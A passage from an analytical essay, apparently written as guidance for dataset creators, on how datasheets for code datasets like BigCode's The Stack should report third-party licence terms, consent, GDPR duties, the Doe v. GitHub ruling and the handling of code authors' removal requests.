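It is less clear whether the duty applies to a model trained on the code. Kocetkov and colleagues summarise both positions. Some people argue that a model is a derivative work of its training data, so the model and its output must follow the licences. Copyleft advocates have pressed this argument most forcefully, which is why BigCode excluded GPL-licensed code, but the lawyer Matthew Butterick has also made it for permissive licences. Others hold that training probably falls under an exception such as fair use.

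If training is fair use, developers need no licence for it, so licence conditions don't apply. If it isn't, a developer who used permissive code would have to work out how a model can carry the millions of notices those licences require. A developer who used unlicensed code would be worse off, because including notices would not make up for the missing licence.

Outsiders can rarely tell which position a given model is in. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) follows licence labels from datasets to models to applications, but it could include only the 7.1 percent of Hugging Face models that declare their training data.

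### *Doe v. GitHub*

American courts have answered a small part of this question. *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, concerns programmers who published code on GitHub and sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. The programmers, whose lawyers include Butterick, complained that the coding tools Copilot and Codex can reproduce their code without the attribution their licences require.

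The appeal concerned section 1202(b) of the US copyright statute, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act added in 1998. It forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. It also forbids distributing copies while knowing that someone has removed this information without authority.

On 16 September 2026 the court upheld the dismissal of this claim. It accepted that the programmers faced enough risk of injury to sue. But by their own account the tools produce new code that never contained the notices, and the court held that this is different from removing a notice from an existing copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) quotes the court's central passage, which calls it "insufficient" to allege only that a similar or derivative work lacks the information. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed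 a brief supporting GitHub, adds that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed a notice.

The question on appeal was whether section 1202(b) covers only identical copies, according to *Doe 1 v. Github*, a page on the AI lawsuit tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Bersh (2026), in a *Stanford Law Review* note published before the ruling, proposed limiting liability to output that exactly matches the training data. The court's approach looks harder on programmers than Bersh's proposal, because the programmers who sued lost even though they had alleged that Copilot sometimes produces identical copies.

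Supporters of the ruling think a broader reading of section 1202 would have been dangerous. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, calls the section a narrow provision that the programmers tried to turn into a new source of liability. Mullin writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that also filed a brief. CCIA warns that the programmers' reading could have created liability for ordinary people who adapt digital content, as well as for AI companies.

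The court did not decide whether training on public code infringes copyright or counts as fair use, so CCIA's headline goes too far in crediting it with saving AI training. Two claims for breach of contract also remain in the lawsuit. National Law Review's *Court Rules in Landmark AI Code Generator Case* reports that the trial court had declined to dismiss the claim that the companies broke open-source licences. The licences may therefore still be found to bind a company that trains on the code.

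The court also left open the programmers' "input" theory, which concerns what happens to code before a model learns from it, and refused to consider it because they had not raised it properly. Dataset creators should pay most attention to this theory because they work with existing copies, and replacing a name in a copyright header looks much more like altering a notice than writing new code does. Hugging Face replaced names to protect privacy, and section 1202(b) applies only to people who knew, or had reason to know, that the change would help or hide infringement. That may well be a good defence, though Bersh argues that courts have applied the intent requirement too weakly for it to limit much. Either way, a datasheet should not cite *Doe v. GitHub* as permission to drop notices.

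### Answering the third-party question

Dataset creators can answer the question about third-party restrictions without taking a side in these disputes. They need to describe the terms on the files, how they detected those terms and what they know to be wrong. For the third version's training release, an answer might look like this:

> Yes. Our ODC-By licence covers only the collection, and each file remains under its author's terms. Software labelled [number] percent of the files "permissive" and [number] percent "no_license", and we left out files where it found a non-permissive licence. Permissive licences generally require anyone who passes on the code to keep the copyright notice and licence text. We do not supply complete notices, and our redaction removed some names from file headers. Users can find the notices through the repository path and commit ID in each row, unless the owner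 has deleted the repository. "No_license" means the software found no licence, so users should assume that the author reserves all rights and should get their own legal advice before using these files. The software read licence files but not source file headers, so some copyleft code probably remains. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced about 0.5 percent of the files they examined in the second version to projects with restrictive licences. We have not measured this for the third version. Our list of permissive licences is at [link], and readers can report errors to [address].

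## Answering the consent question

A licence sets out what users may do with a file. Gebru and colleagues ask separately whether the person who wrote the file agreed to be in a dataset. Dataset creators who answer yes have to reproduce the words that people agreed to. Consent in this sense requires a request and a reply, and the makers of nearly all mined code datasets sent no request, so the accurate answer for those datasets is no.

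Creators rarely answer with only "no", probably because it looks like an admission of wrongdoing. Two published datasheets show what they tend to add. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of benchmarks for code models, states that its creators did not ask directly, but collected only permissively licensed code and followed GitHub's acceptable use policies. *Industry Classification of GitHub Repositories Using the North American Industry Classification System* (Xu and Quispe, 2026) covers 6,588 repositories labelled by industry. Its datasheet states that GitHub users consent to the public visibility of their repositories under the site's terms, though not specifically to the labelling. Neither answer is dishonest, but a hurried reader could think that the people who wrote the code had agreed to its inclusion in the dataset.

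Instead of consent, dataset creators commonly rely on the open-source licence, the platform's terms of service, the fact that the code is public, or the silence of people who could have objected.

### The licence as consent

The licence is the best substitute for asking consent because the owner of the code chose it. The MIT licence gives anyone who obtains a copy permission to deal in the software "without restriction", including the right to copy, modify, distribute and sell it. If the licence counts as consent, people who publish under MIT have already agreed to every later use, and miners don't need to ask them again.

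Contributors to NixOS, an open-source operating system, argued about this in July 2026, in the forum thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. One contributor objected to the dataset and saw no contradiction in wanting other people to benefit from the code while refusing to have it in a training set. An opponent quoted the MIT licence and asked whether the author had granted that permission. As a young free software advocate, the opponent had learned to imagine their worst enemy using their code in the way they would like least, and to publish only if the benefit to everyone else outweighed that. By this reasoning, programmers with strong views should express them when they choose a licence.

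The objector replied that the MIT licence also requires people to keep the copyright notice, and that The Stack leaves its users to find the notices themselves. Another participant accepted training as long as companies followed the licence terms, but complained that they take from open source and give little back. Another was happy for contributions to the project to be used for training, since models would then get better at Nix, the project's own language, and promised to put the removal request on the Steering Committee's agenda.

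The opponent has the stronger argument about copyright. An author who wanted to rule out certain uses should not have picked a licence that allows all of them, and the objector's point about notices concerns whether Hugging Face complied with the licence, not whether the contributor agreed to it. But a licence still doesn't amount to consent in a datasheet, for four reasons.

**A licence gives consent on copyright only.** A programmer who chooses the MIT licence permits others to copy the code, but can't consent for customers whose email addresses are in a test file, or for someone thanked in a comment for reporting a bug. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on Hugging Face's site, one participant says the Apache licence is effectively consent "so far as copyright goes", but thinks it goes no further.

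**Many authors chose their licence before anyone trained models on code.** The same participant points out that Apache 2.0 is about 20 years old, and that research ethics boards expect people to know the likely consequences before they agree to take part. Defenders of the licence can answer that an open-ended permission is supposed to cover uses nobody has thought of. That is a good answer about copyright, but informed consent means agreeing to something in particular. The objection is weaker for recent code, since a programmer who picks MIT in 2026 almost certainly knows about AI training. Dataset creators could in principle separate older licence choices from recent ones, but the dates in the third version of The Stack probably show only when a repository last changed, not when its owner chose the licence.

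**It has conditions.** A miner who drops the copyright notices can't rely with much confidence on a permission that depends on keeping them.

**One person chose the licence for everybody.** People who contribute to a project normally accept its existing licence, so in some sense they have agreed to the terms. But they can't change the terms later or, as the NixOS contributor found, withdraw the project from the dataset themselves. If a classmate copies a student's script into an MIT-licensed project, the student hasn't agreed to anything.

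A creator can still report the licences as evidence of what owners were willing to allow. The second and third versions of The Stack lack that evidence for every file labelled "no_license".

### Terms of service and public code

Researchers have disagreed about whether GitHub's terms allow mining. *Public Git Archive* (2018) included complete commit histories, with names and email addresses, and stated that the terms explicitly allowed passing on such information for research or archiving. *PHANTOM* (2019), which presents a method for finding well-engineered projects on GitHub, stated that the terms did not generally permit mining on its scale. Its researchers negotiated an agreement with GitHub, which asked them not to publish the details. They also replaced the names and addresses in their data with placeholders. The two teams may have had different clauses in mind, one about sharing information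 and the other about the load on GitHub's servers. Either way, since researchers who mined GitHub disagreed about what the terms allowed, ordinary users are unlikely to have understood them as consent to mining.

The current terms are clearer, since they show openly that GitHub expects companies to collect public code. But users accept them to get an account, and the agreement is with GitHub, not with whoever builds the dataset. Many people also don't read such documents. For *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*, Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2024) surveyed 574 developers and asked those who used AI tools at work whether they read the tools' terms. Only 11 percent always read them in full, and 26 percent never read them. Those were the terms of AI products, but it would be surprising if people read GitHub's more carefully.

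The code being public is an even weaker substitute for consent. Xu and Quispe correctly write that users consent to public visibility, but Gebru and colleagues ask whether people consented to the collection and use of their data. Someone who is happy for strangers to read their repository may still object to finding it in a training set.

Claims that a dataset uses only public data also need checking. Xu and Quispe sorted repositories into American, European and Australian groups by the country recorded for the owner's account in GitHub's internal data warehouse. Visitors to the site probably can't see that field. Xu and Quispe sensibly left the country out of the release, but owners did not make it public by making their code public.

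Xu and Quispe work at GitHub, which has an email address for every account. They considered it infeasible to notify the owners of millions of source repositories, but the published dataset has fewer than 7,000 repositories, and they could have asked the owners of those. Most miners would find it much harder to ask.

### BigCode's middle position

BigCode relied on licences but also let repository owners remove their code. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* describes this approach as "between implicit and explicit consent". BigCode reasons that an open-source licence usually indicates a willingness to have one's work reused. It added the option to remove code because many programmers chose their licences before the recent code models appeared.

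BigCode adds that it kept only licences without an attribution clause, because it couldn't guarantee that a model would credit the right people. The claim about the licences is wrong on any ordinary reading, since MIT and Apache, which cover about two thirds of the repositories where BigCode found a licence, both require attribution. The Governance Card itself tells users of the dataset to follow attribution clauses. BigCode was right to worry about attribution, but its choice of licences did not solve the problem.

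Members of BigCode ran interviews and workshops with 50 participants between January and March 2023 to find out what people thought of the arrangement. They recruited at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science and AI; at The Turing Way, a community that writes a handbook on reproducible research; and at two public events on open data and the internet. Participants thought it was better to know about the use of their code and to have a choice. Most felt neutral or positive about models being trained on their permissively licensed work, and no interviewee wanted to leave the dataset.

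These participants were mostly research scientists, engineers and community managers in North America and Europe. People who attend workshops on open data are likely to approve of sharing. One of the Governance Card's authors also worked at the Turing Institute. The interviews are good evidence that some well-informed people don't mind, but not of how the average code author feels.

BigCode also asked people who did leave why they wanted to. Several reasons came up repeatedly:

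- They wanted BigCode to ask first, instead of leaving them to object.
- They thought it unfair to use their code without paying them.
- They worried that someone might trace a model's output back to their work and hold them legally responsible.
- They considered their code too poor to train on.
- Their code contained personal information that they did not want to expose.

Only the first two are complaints about consent or fairness. The others are practical worries, and a dataset creator could address some of them without asking permission, for example by improving redaction. BigCode admits that opting out may not remove all of a person's code from the dataset, because other people may have copied it into their own repositories.

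Silence can count as agreement only if people know they can object, so the lack of a removal request from someone who has never heard of The Stack is not evidence that they agreed. In *Opt-out form*, a defender of the dataset argued that its removal process made it more "consensual" than the usual practice of scraping GitHub in secret. A critic answered with a dictionary definition of consent and called the comparison a false dichotomy, since Hugging Face could also have asked permission. A right to leave is an improvement on secret collection, but people can have that right without ever having agreed to join. When BigCode included unlicensed code in the second version, the removal process was the only part of its middle position that still applied to those files.

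### Consent and legitimate interest in EU law

Under the EU's GDPR, an organisation that processes personal data needs one of six legal grounds, and consent is one of them. People must give consent freely, for a specific purpose, after learning what it involves, and through a statement or some other clear action. Silence does not count, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Developers therefore do not meet this definition of consent just by publishing code under a permissive licence or by not filling in a removal form.

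Miners are more likely to rely on another ground, legitimate interest, which doesn't require anyone's agreement. The organisation must have a lawful interest, such as research or building a product, and must need the data to pursue it. It must also weigh that interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, and may not go ahead if theirs are stronger. The law gives children particular protection, which matters for a site that teenagers use. People can object, and the organisation must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

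A removal form is therefore a way to object to processing based on legitimate interest. A miner who relies on legitimate interest should answer "no" to the consent question and name that ground. A miner who answers "yes" claims to have met the GDPR's definition of consent, and readers may ask how people can withdraw it. In 2023, BigCode described the legal basis for its collection as still evolving.

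Silence has more effect in EU copyright law. Companies may mine works they can lawfully access unless the copyright holder has reserved the right, and Stalnaker and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting such reservations. An author who never objects may therefore have lost the chance to stop a company from copying the code, without having consented to the use of any personal data in it. A datasheet shouldn't report the lack of an objection as consent.

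### How many code authors mind

It is hard to say how many code authors object to these practices, because researchers have asked different groups different questions. Besides the study by Stalnaker and colleagues, there is *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 32 people who use, build or study code models, including six who had asked for their code to be removed from The Stack. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the views of the public with those of people who work on AI and language technology.

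| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stalnaker and colleagues, 2024 | 554 developers familiar with AI coding tools | 41% would be neither pleased nor displeased if someone trained on their code without permission |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | 32 practitioners | 6 mentioned consent when defining ethical code generation; 3 of the people who had left The Stack wanted opt-in |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026 | The public | 90% oppose training on copyrighted material without explicit consent; 4% are in favour |
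| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026 | Practitioners | 64% oppose it; 31% are in favour |

The gap between 41 percent indifferent and 90 percent opposed is smaller than it looks because the surveys asked different questions. Stalnaker and colleagues asked how people would feel about their own code, while the 2026 survey asked what companies should be allowed to do. Someone might not care about an old script and still think that companies should ask permission. The 2026 survey also asked about "copyrighted material" rather than code. That phrase probably makes most people think of novels and songs, which rarely come with a licence that lets everyone copy them.

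The samples also appear to be biased in different ways. Stalnaker and colleagues wrote to 30,659 people who had shown an interest in AI coding projects on GitHub, and fewer than 2 percent took part. They acknowledge that frequent users of AI tools are probably over-represented. Xu and colleagues had a 12 percent response rate among people who had left The Stack, compared with 3.3 percent for their earlier invitations. Surveys on this subject may therefore attract people who already feel strongly about it.

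Developers told Stalnaker and colleagues that they would be happy or even proud to see their open-source code in training data, but not their employers' proprietary code, which might contain secrets. One would be glad to have contributed if permission was explicit, or implicit through a licence such as BSD, and displeased otherwise. Others thought that anyone with strong views should choose a licence that reflects them. A respondent who had opted out of The Stack told Xu and colleagues that models should train only on code that developers volunteer, even if the code was released under the MIT licence before language models became widespread.

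I think these surveys best support the view that most open-source developers don't mind very much and a minority minds a great deal. None of the surveys covers ordinary GitHub users, such as students with a few exercises in a public repository. Creators should therefore avoid writing that most code authors would have agreed. Even if that were true, it would not answer the consent question for the rest.

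### Asking first, paying, and promising not to train

Miners could instead ask owners for consent before collecting their code. Xu and colleagues think this would be difficult for millions of repositories, since many owners publish no contact details. But even a low rate of agreement might yield a lot of code. If a miner could reach the owners of all 173 million repositories in the third version's training release and 2 percent agreed, their 3.5 million repositories would contain about 98 billion tokens at the average size, roughly half the training set of the first version. This is only an illustration, because agreeing to share code is not the same as answering a survey. Millions of unsolicited emails would also annoy many of the people whose wishes the miner meant to respect, and the volunteers would not be typical of GitHub. A model trained on a fiftieth of the data would probably be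 worse, which even people interested in ethical sourcing may not accept. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 16 percent of respondents would tolerate no loss of accuracy, and another 28 percent would tolerate at most 10 percent.

Participants in *Opt-out form* suggested an easier method, modelled on robots.txt, the file websites use to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Owners could put a similar file in their repositories to allow or refuse training. Crawlers already look for licence files, so reading one more file would take almost no extra work. The method would still depend on owners hearing about it, and if a missing file meant "no", the first such dataset would be tiny.

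Xu and colleagues recommend that owners who object adopt a licence that forbids AI training. This puts the burden on the owners, and a participant in the NixOS thread argues that code with such a restriction is no longer open source. The licence may also not work, because detection software could fail to recognise an unusual licence and label the files "no_license", in which case the third version's rules would keep them.

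*Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how companies now pay for private code. In June 2026, Google invited some Android developers to sell it the code behind their apps. The email did not say the code was for AI, though a page it linked to did. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, had arranged more than 150 sales of company data by October, and in April sellers were typically receiving between $10,000 and $100,000. One founder got about $25,000 for the code of a failed crypto business. In August, Google won an auction for the data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, including some 30 million lines of code, with a bid of $10 million.

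Payment on this scale is not feasible for public code. Even at one dollar per repository, the third version's training release would cost $173 million, while BigCode paid crowdworkers a total of $39,000 to mark up personal information. A respondent to Stalnaker and colleagues warned that if payment were compulsory, only the largest companies could compete. Buying code also doesn't settle the consent question. The company usually owns the code and can sell it, but the employees who wrote the commits and messages may never learn of the sale. A datasheet for bought code should report who signed the contract and whether anyone asked the programmers for consent.

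Some platforms promise not to train AI models on their users' work. Codeberg's members approved a promise that covers other user data as well as code, but it binds only Codeberg. Anyone can still copy public projects from the site, and Greshake Tzovaras and colleagues complain that AI companies' crawlers regularly overload its servers. A miner who collects from Codeberg can't cite the platform's terms as consent. The members said they consider such models incompatible with responsible free software, so the miner should expect many of the code authors to object, and should mention this in the datasheet.

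### Three answers

An evasive answer for a dataset like the third version of The Stack might read:

> Yes. We collected only public code, which its authors chose to share under GitHub's terms of service. Anyone who objects can ask us to remove their code.

Most of this answer may be true, apart from the "yes", but none of it describes asking anyone for consent. The creators also give no wording that people agreed to, because there isn't any.

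A more honest answer resembles the one for *Long Code Arena*:

> We did not ask for consent directly. However, we chose code with permissive licences, and repository owners can ask us to remove their work.

Readers can tell from the answer that nobody asked for consent. But the word "directly" suggests that people consented indirectly, and the creators don't mention contributors who had no say in the licence. The answer would also be inaccurate for the third version, which includes files without a licence.

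An adequate answer is longer:

> We did not ask code authors for consent before we collected or published their code, because [reason]. We do not treat licences, GitHub's terms, public access or silence as consent. Software found a permissive licence for [number] percent of the files and no licence for the rest. Repository owners chose those licences, in many cases before anyone trained models on code, and other contributors may disagree with the choice. Some files contain personal information about people who never chose a licence. For personal data covered by EU law, we rely on [legal ground], and our reasoning is at [link]. Repository owners can request removal at [link], and other contributors [can or cannot]. We know that some code authors object to our collecting their work without asking.

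## Notifying code authors and handling removal requests

Programmers can object to a dataset only if they know it exists, and their objections have an effect only if someone acts on them. Creators of mined-code datasets should therefore work out their datasheet answers on notification, withdrawal and maintenance together.

The datasheet for *Long Code Arena* gives much the same answer on notice as on consent. The dataset's creators notified nobody, but they chose permissively licensed code. However, an author who licenses code for copying may still not know that someone has copied it into a dataset.

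### The duty to inform people in EU law

Article 14 of the GDPR applies to organisations that get personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned, which would include a miner who copies account names from GitHub. The organisation has to tell each person who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal ground, what kinds of data it holds, where it got them, who will receive them and how long it will keep them. It also has to explain the person's rights, including the rights to object and to complain to a regulator.

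The organisation must give notice within a month of collecting the data, or sooner if it passes the data on before then. If Hugging Face owed people individual notices for the third version of The Stack, those notices were due about ten months before the release.

The law makes an exception where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and lists scientific research and archiving in the public interest as likely cases. Whether the exception applies depends partly on the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards in place. A miner who relies on it must still protect people's rights, in particular by publishing the information they would otherwise have been sent.

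Regulators have accepted that scraping often falls under the exception. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, wrote in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT that informing everyone whose data is scraped is usually not practicable, but that the exception applies only if the organisation meets all its conditions. In its December 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board suggested further measures, such as publicity in the media and an opt-out list that people can join before scraping starts. France's regulator, the CNIL, advised in February 2025 that a general notice on the developer's website can be enough when the developer cannot contact people. Miners should give the date of any guidance they rely on, because advice on AI training changes quickly.

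The exception is weaker for an organisation that has people's contact details. In 2019 the Polish regulator fined a company that had compiled a database of business owners from public registers. The company had emailed the people whose email addresses it held and put a notice on its website for the millions of others, arguing that writing to them would cost too much. The regulator disagreed because the company had postal addresses or phone numbers for many of them. A court later upheld much of the decision but set aside the amount of the fine. Of the roughly 90,000 people who got the email, more than 12,000 (about 13 percent) objected. Business owners in a commercial database differ from programmers in a training set, but the figure suggests that many more people object when told directly.

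What a team mines affects how easily it can justify not notifying authors. The third version's crawler collected no commit records, so Hugging Face has no ready list of email addresses, and the GDPR doesn't generally make organisations gather more personal data just to comply with it. A team that mines commits has an email address for nearly every author, so it would have more trouble arguing that it couldn't reach them. A team with only a few hundred repositories would struggle to argue that notifying authors takes disproportionate effort.

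### Emailing developers

GitHub's acceptable use policies also discourage mass emails. They have long prohibited using information from the site for spam, including unsolicited emails to users, however the sender got the addresses. Researchers may use public, non-personal information if they publish their results open access, and archivists may use public information for archiving. BigCode repeats the rules on research and spam on the second version's dataset card and accepts "do not contact" requests by email.

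Sending someone a single notice about their own data is arguably not spam, particularly if the law requires it. A miner who wants to send such notices should still ask GitHub first and report the answer in the datasheet.

In 2016, programmers complained that academics were taking their email addresses from GHTorrent, a research copy of GitHub's public event data, to send them surveys, and the maintainer stopped distributing the addresses. Stalnaker and colleagues found that few developers answer such surveys. An emailed notice that a developer's code is in a dataset doesn't need a reply, but presumably many recipients would not read it either. Many commits also carry a no-reply address that GitHub supplies to keep the real one private, so emails would miss some of the people who care most about privacy.

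GitHub can reach its users much more easily than a miner can. According to heise online's *Only with opt-out*, it announced in advance that it would train its Copilot models on people's interactions with the assistant from 24 April 2026, and let them object before the change took effect. The change covered the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not Business and Enterprise customers. An outside miner cannot reach users this way unless GitHub agrees to help, but it can follow the same order by giving notice and a chance to object before it uses the code.

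### What BigCode announced, and when

BigCode had copied the repositories for the first version of The Stack by June 2022 and announced the dataset in October. The dates below come mostly from *The BigCode Project Governance Card*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2021 to June 2022 | The team copies the repositories |
| 27 October 2022 | BigCode announces The Stack |
| 31 October 2022 | Cut-off for removal from release 1.1, according to Ben Allal and colleagues |
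| 15 November 2022 | BigCode launches its lookup tool, "Am I in The Stack?"; also the cut-off for release 1.1, according to BigCode's release history |
| 1 December 2022 | BigCode publishes release 1.1 |
| 12 December 2022 | BigCode posts a reminder about the tool and the right to remove code |
| 22 December 2022 | BigCode releases the SantaCoder model |
| 9 February 2023 | Cut-off for removal from release 1.2 |
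| 20 March 2023 | BigCode announces release 1.2 |
| 4 May 2023 | BigCode releases the StarCoder model |

Ben Allal and colleagues write that release 1.1 covered removal requests made before 31 October 2022, but the release history in BigCode's *Datasets* gives the cut-off as 15 November. According to Ben Allal and colleagues, nine people asked for removal before the October date. Of their 299 repositories, 161 were not in the dataset because they lacked a permissive licence. BigCode removed the other 138 for release 1.1 and left later requests until release 1.2.

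Neither date left people much time to request removal. If the cut-off was 31 October, they had four days after the announcement, and the lookup tool did not yet exist. If it was 15 November, they could use the tool only on the day it came out. Ben Allal and colleagues are probably more reliable on the date, since they also report how many requests arrived and what happened to them. Someone who asked on 7 November can't tell from these documents whether release 1.1, and therefore SantaCoder's training data, included their code.

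The reminder came eleven days after release 1.1, but it gave people eight weeks to get their code out of release 1.2, which BigCode used to train StarCoder.

BigCode made these announcements on Twitter. It also held meetups at two AI research conferences in December, and its *Milestones* describes the one at EMNLP, a language processing conference, as raising awareness. These were sensible ways to reach AI researchers, but most people with code on GitHub don't follow AI projects on Twitter or attend such conferences. BigCode has not estimated how many code authors it reached.

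For the second version, BigCode gave notice before training the StarCoder2 models. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* describes how the team announced the coming training run on X (formerly Twitter), added the new repositories to the lookup tool and accepted removal requests until 20 November 2023. The number in the post's web address encodes a posting date of 6 November, so developers had two weeks. This was short, but it was the best notice in the history of The Stack, because people could check for their code and object before anyone trained on it.

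The dates conflict here too. According to BigCode, StarCoder2 was trained on release 2.0.1, which left out repositories whose owners had asked for removal before 20 October 2023. If that is right, the cut-off came before the announcement, so nobody who responded to the post kept their code out of the model. It seems more likely that one digit of the month is wrong. These documents contain similar errors. The Governance Card dates the announcement of release 1.2 to March 2022, and the card for the deduplicated first version gives that release's cut-off as February 2022, both before the dataset existed.

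Hugging Face's dataset cards for the third version of The Stack do not mention notifying code authors before the release. Hugging Face applied existing removal requests, but only people who had already heard of The Stack could have made them.

### How a removal request works

People can enter a GitHub username on the "Am I in The Stack?" web page to see which of that account's repositories are in the dataset. If any are, the page links to a request form on GitHub, which a logged-in user can submit in two clicks.

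The original procedure was slower. Kocetkov and colleagues asked people to submit a form with their GitHub username and the email address they used for commits. BigCode then invited them to a private repository, where they opened an issue asking for removal. Opening the issue proved that they controlled the account, which a team member checked by hand. A request covered every public repository under the account, and people could not select individual ones.

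People now request removal by opening an issue in BigCode's public list of requests, and software can check that the username matches the owner of the code. Requesters can name particular repositories, commits or GitHub issues. BigCode removes the code in the next release and keeps a record of the request so that the code stays out of future versions.

Removal requests need some proof of ownership, since otherwise anyone could remove a rival's project. But people who have lost access to their account can't provide it, and neither can people who never had an account, such as customers whose addresses are in someone's test file. They have to write to BigCode's contact address. Moving the requests to a public list also lets anyone see who objected and to which code, which is awkward for someone who wants to remove a repository because it contains personal information.

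If the stored record lists repositories by name, a renamed project could reappear in the next version. Using GitHub's numeric repository ID would prevent this, and the third version already includes that ID in every row. It is also unclear whether a request to remove everything covers repositories that the person creates later. Someone who had all their code removed in 2023 may well have new projects in the third version, and a datasheet should state whether they have to ask again.

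### Requests that waited for years

The number of requests has grown a great deal, although the figures count different things.

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Release 1.1, autumn 2022 | 9 people, 299 repositories, 138 of them in the dataset |
| Training data for StarCoder, early 2023 | 44 people |
| Training data for StarCoder2, November 2023 | 91 users and organisations, 1,561 repositories, 22,066 files |
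| Public list on GitHub, some time later | More than 1,700 requests |

The last figure comes from a participant in the *Opt-out form* discussion on Hugging Face's site. In another thread there, *Legal issue(s)*, a complainant links to their own request, number 1,946 on the list.

Removing code at its authors' request barely shrinks the dataset. The StarCoder2 team removed 22,066 files this way, about 0.003 percent of the 654 million it scanned at that stage and fewer than it removed as possible malware. The need to protect data quality therefore can't explain delays in removing code.

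BigCode planned to update the first version of The Stack every three months. According to BigCode's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, the cut-off for removal requests was 9 February 2023 for release 1.2 and 29 July 2026 for the next release, 1.3. On the planned schedule, BigCode would have published about a dozen releases in between. Someone who asked the day after the 2023 cut-off waited nearly three and a half years for BigCode to remove their code from the first version.

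BigCode initially handled removal requests better with the second version of The Stack. Release 2.1.0 removed repositories whose owners had asked before 9 April 2024, but BigCode lists no later release of that version. Anyone who asked later in 2024 would have had to wait until the July 2026 releases for any version of The Stack to reflect their request.

BigCode also planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict the terms of use if it could no longer maintain it. Instead the first version stayed online, and its Hugging Face page showed more than 10,000 downloads in a single month in 2025. BigCode had many volunteers and finished its main models by early 2024, so probably nobody was still responsible for maintaining the dataset. The new releases in July 2026 may have prompted the clean-up.

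In a complaint titled *Legal issue(s)*, one person pointed out that the first request on the public list was more than a year old and that nothing had happened. The participant who counted 1,700 requests also believed that the earliest ones had gone unanswered and that the code had not been removed.

An open request doesn't prove that the code is still in the dataset, however. Another complainant, also under the title *Legal issue(s)*, learned from the lookup tool that their repositories were gone from release 2.1. BigCode may therefore have acted on some requests without closing them or telling the people who made them. Closing each request with a note naming the release that removed the code would have prevented many of these complaints.

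Where the GDPR applies, an organisation has one month to respond to a request about personal data, or up to three months if the case is complicated. It may have grounds to refuse, for instance if deletion would seriously impair research, but it still has to answer. Promising to remove code in the next release doesn't meet this deadline unless releases come often. Hugging Face removes code from the third version before each patch release, but gives no schedule for patch releases.

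### Older copies and trained models

Removing code from a new release leaves it in the older ones. The complainant behind request 1,946 had a project without an open-source licence in the dataset, and wanted distribution to stop until the project was removed. Hugging Face's team replied with a link to the request form, which the complainant had already used. The complainant objected that the code would stay online until the next release, and that people could still download older versions after that.

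BigCode tried to deal with downloaded copies through its terms of use. Under the *Dataset Card for The Stack*, people who download the first version agree to update to the most recent usable release, and BigCode promises to email them when that release changes. Users of the second version have a similar duty to update. Both duties are hard to enforce. People had downloaded the first version 50,200 times by 3 May 2023, and BigCode can't check what they did with it.

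The second version came without file contents, with the advantage that a new user could no longer find a removed repository through the newest release. The third version includes the files, so every download is a complete copy that its makers can't recall. Hugging Face's cards for the third version mention no duty to update.

The GDPR requires organisations that delete personal data to tell those who received it, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A dataset's maintainers could do this by publishing a list of what they removed, so that users can delete the same files. Common Crawl, which maintains an open archive of web pages, found that many users of its data did not know about the legal removal requests it had received, so it published all of them in a post that it has since marked as obsolete. However, a list of removed projects points people with old copies to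 the code that someone wanted gone. Publishing only the hashes of the removed files is safer, because a hash is useful only to someone who already has the file.

Maintainers also have to decide whether to keep old releases online. Researchers need them to reproduce earlier results, but *Legal issue(s)* shows that code authors feel differently about keeping them available. A reasonable compromise is to leave the list of identifiers and hashes for each old release online and withdraw the files of people who asked for removal. BigCode also keeps the original collection from which it built the first version. Only the project's stewards can access it, and the Governance Card gives no date for deleting it. A datasheet should cover such internal copies too, because Gebru and colleagues ask about limits on retention.

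There is still no reliable method for removing one person's code from a trained model. The complainant whose code had been removed from release 2.1 also objected that BigCode trained StarCoder2 on release 2.0.1, despite requiring users to update. This criticism is a little unfair, because BigCode published the model before the cut-off for release 2.1.0. But the duty to update achieves little once training is over, because a request that misses the training cut-off cannot remove code from that model.

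Under Software Heritage's principles for language models trained on its archive, authors should be able to exclude their code before training starts. Users of the second version must accept these principles if they train models. Di Cosmo (2026), speaking for Software Heritage in Paris in May, noted that this version is widely used and asked who was respecting the principles.

### Contributors to other people's repositories

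Only repository owners can use the procedure. BigCode chose this restriction to follow GitHub's rules, under which the owner controls a repository, and because software can easily check who the owner is. The NixOS contributor who objected to the third version therefore could not withdraw the project's code.

Giving every contributor the right to remove a project would be unfair, because in a project with thousands of contributors, one person could overrule all the others, including those who want their code in the dataset. Kocetkov and colleagues considered a compromise of accepting requests for files or repositories that GH Archive links to the person's account through past uploads. BigCode now lets people list commits and issues in a removal request, but its instructions still mention only repositories that the requester owns.

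A dataset creator could at least remove files that the requester wrote alone and remove their name from the rest. This requires the project's history, which the third version doesn't include but which can be looked up using the commit ID in each row. If the creator can't do even this, the datasheet should state plainly that contributors have no way to withdraw.

Owners have a similar problem, since a removal request doesn't cover copies of their code in other people's repositories. A participant in the NixOS thread asked whether each fork counts as its own repository, and nobody answered. Each fork probably does, because it has a different owner. Hugging Face could handle this better in the third version than in earlier ones, since the full release lists every repository that contains a given file. It could use that list to find exact copies of a removed file and delete those that clearly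 began in the requester's project.

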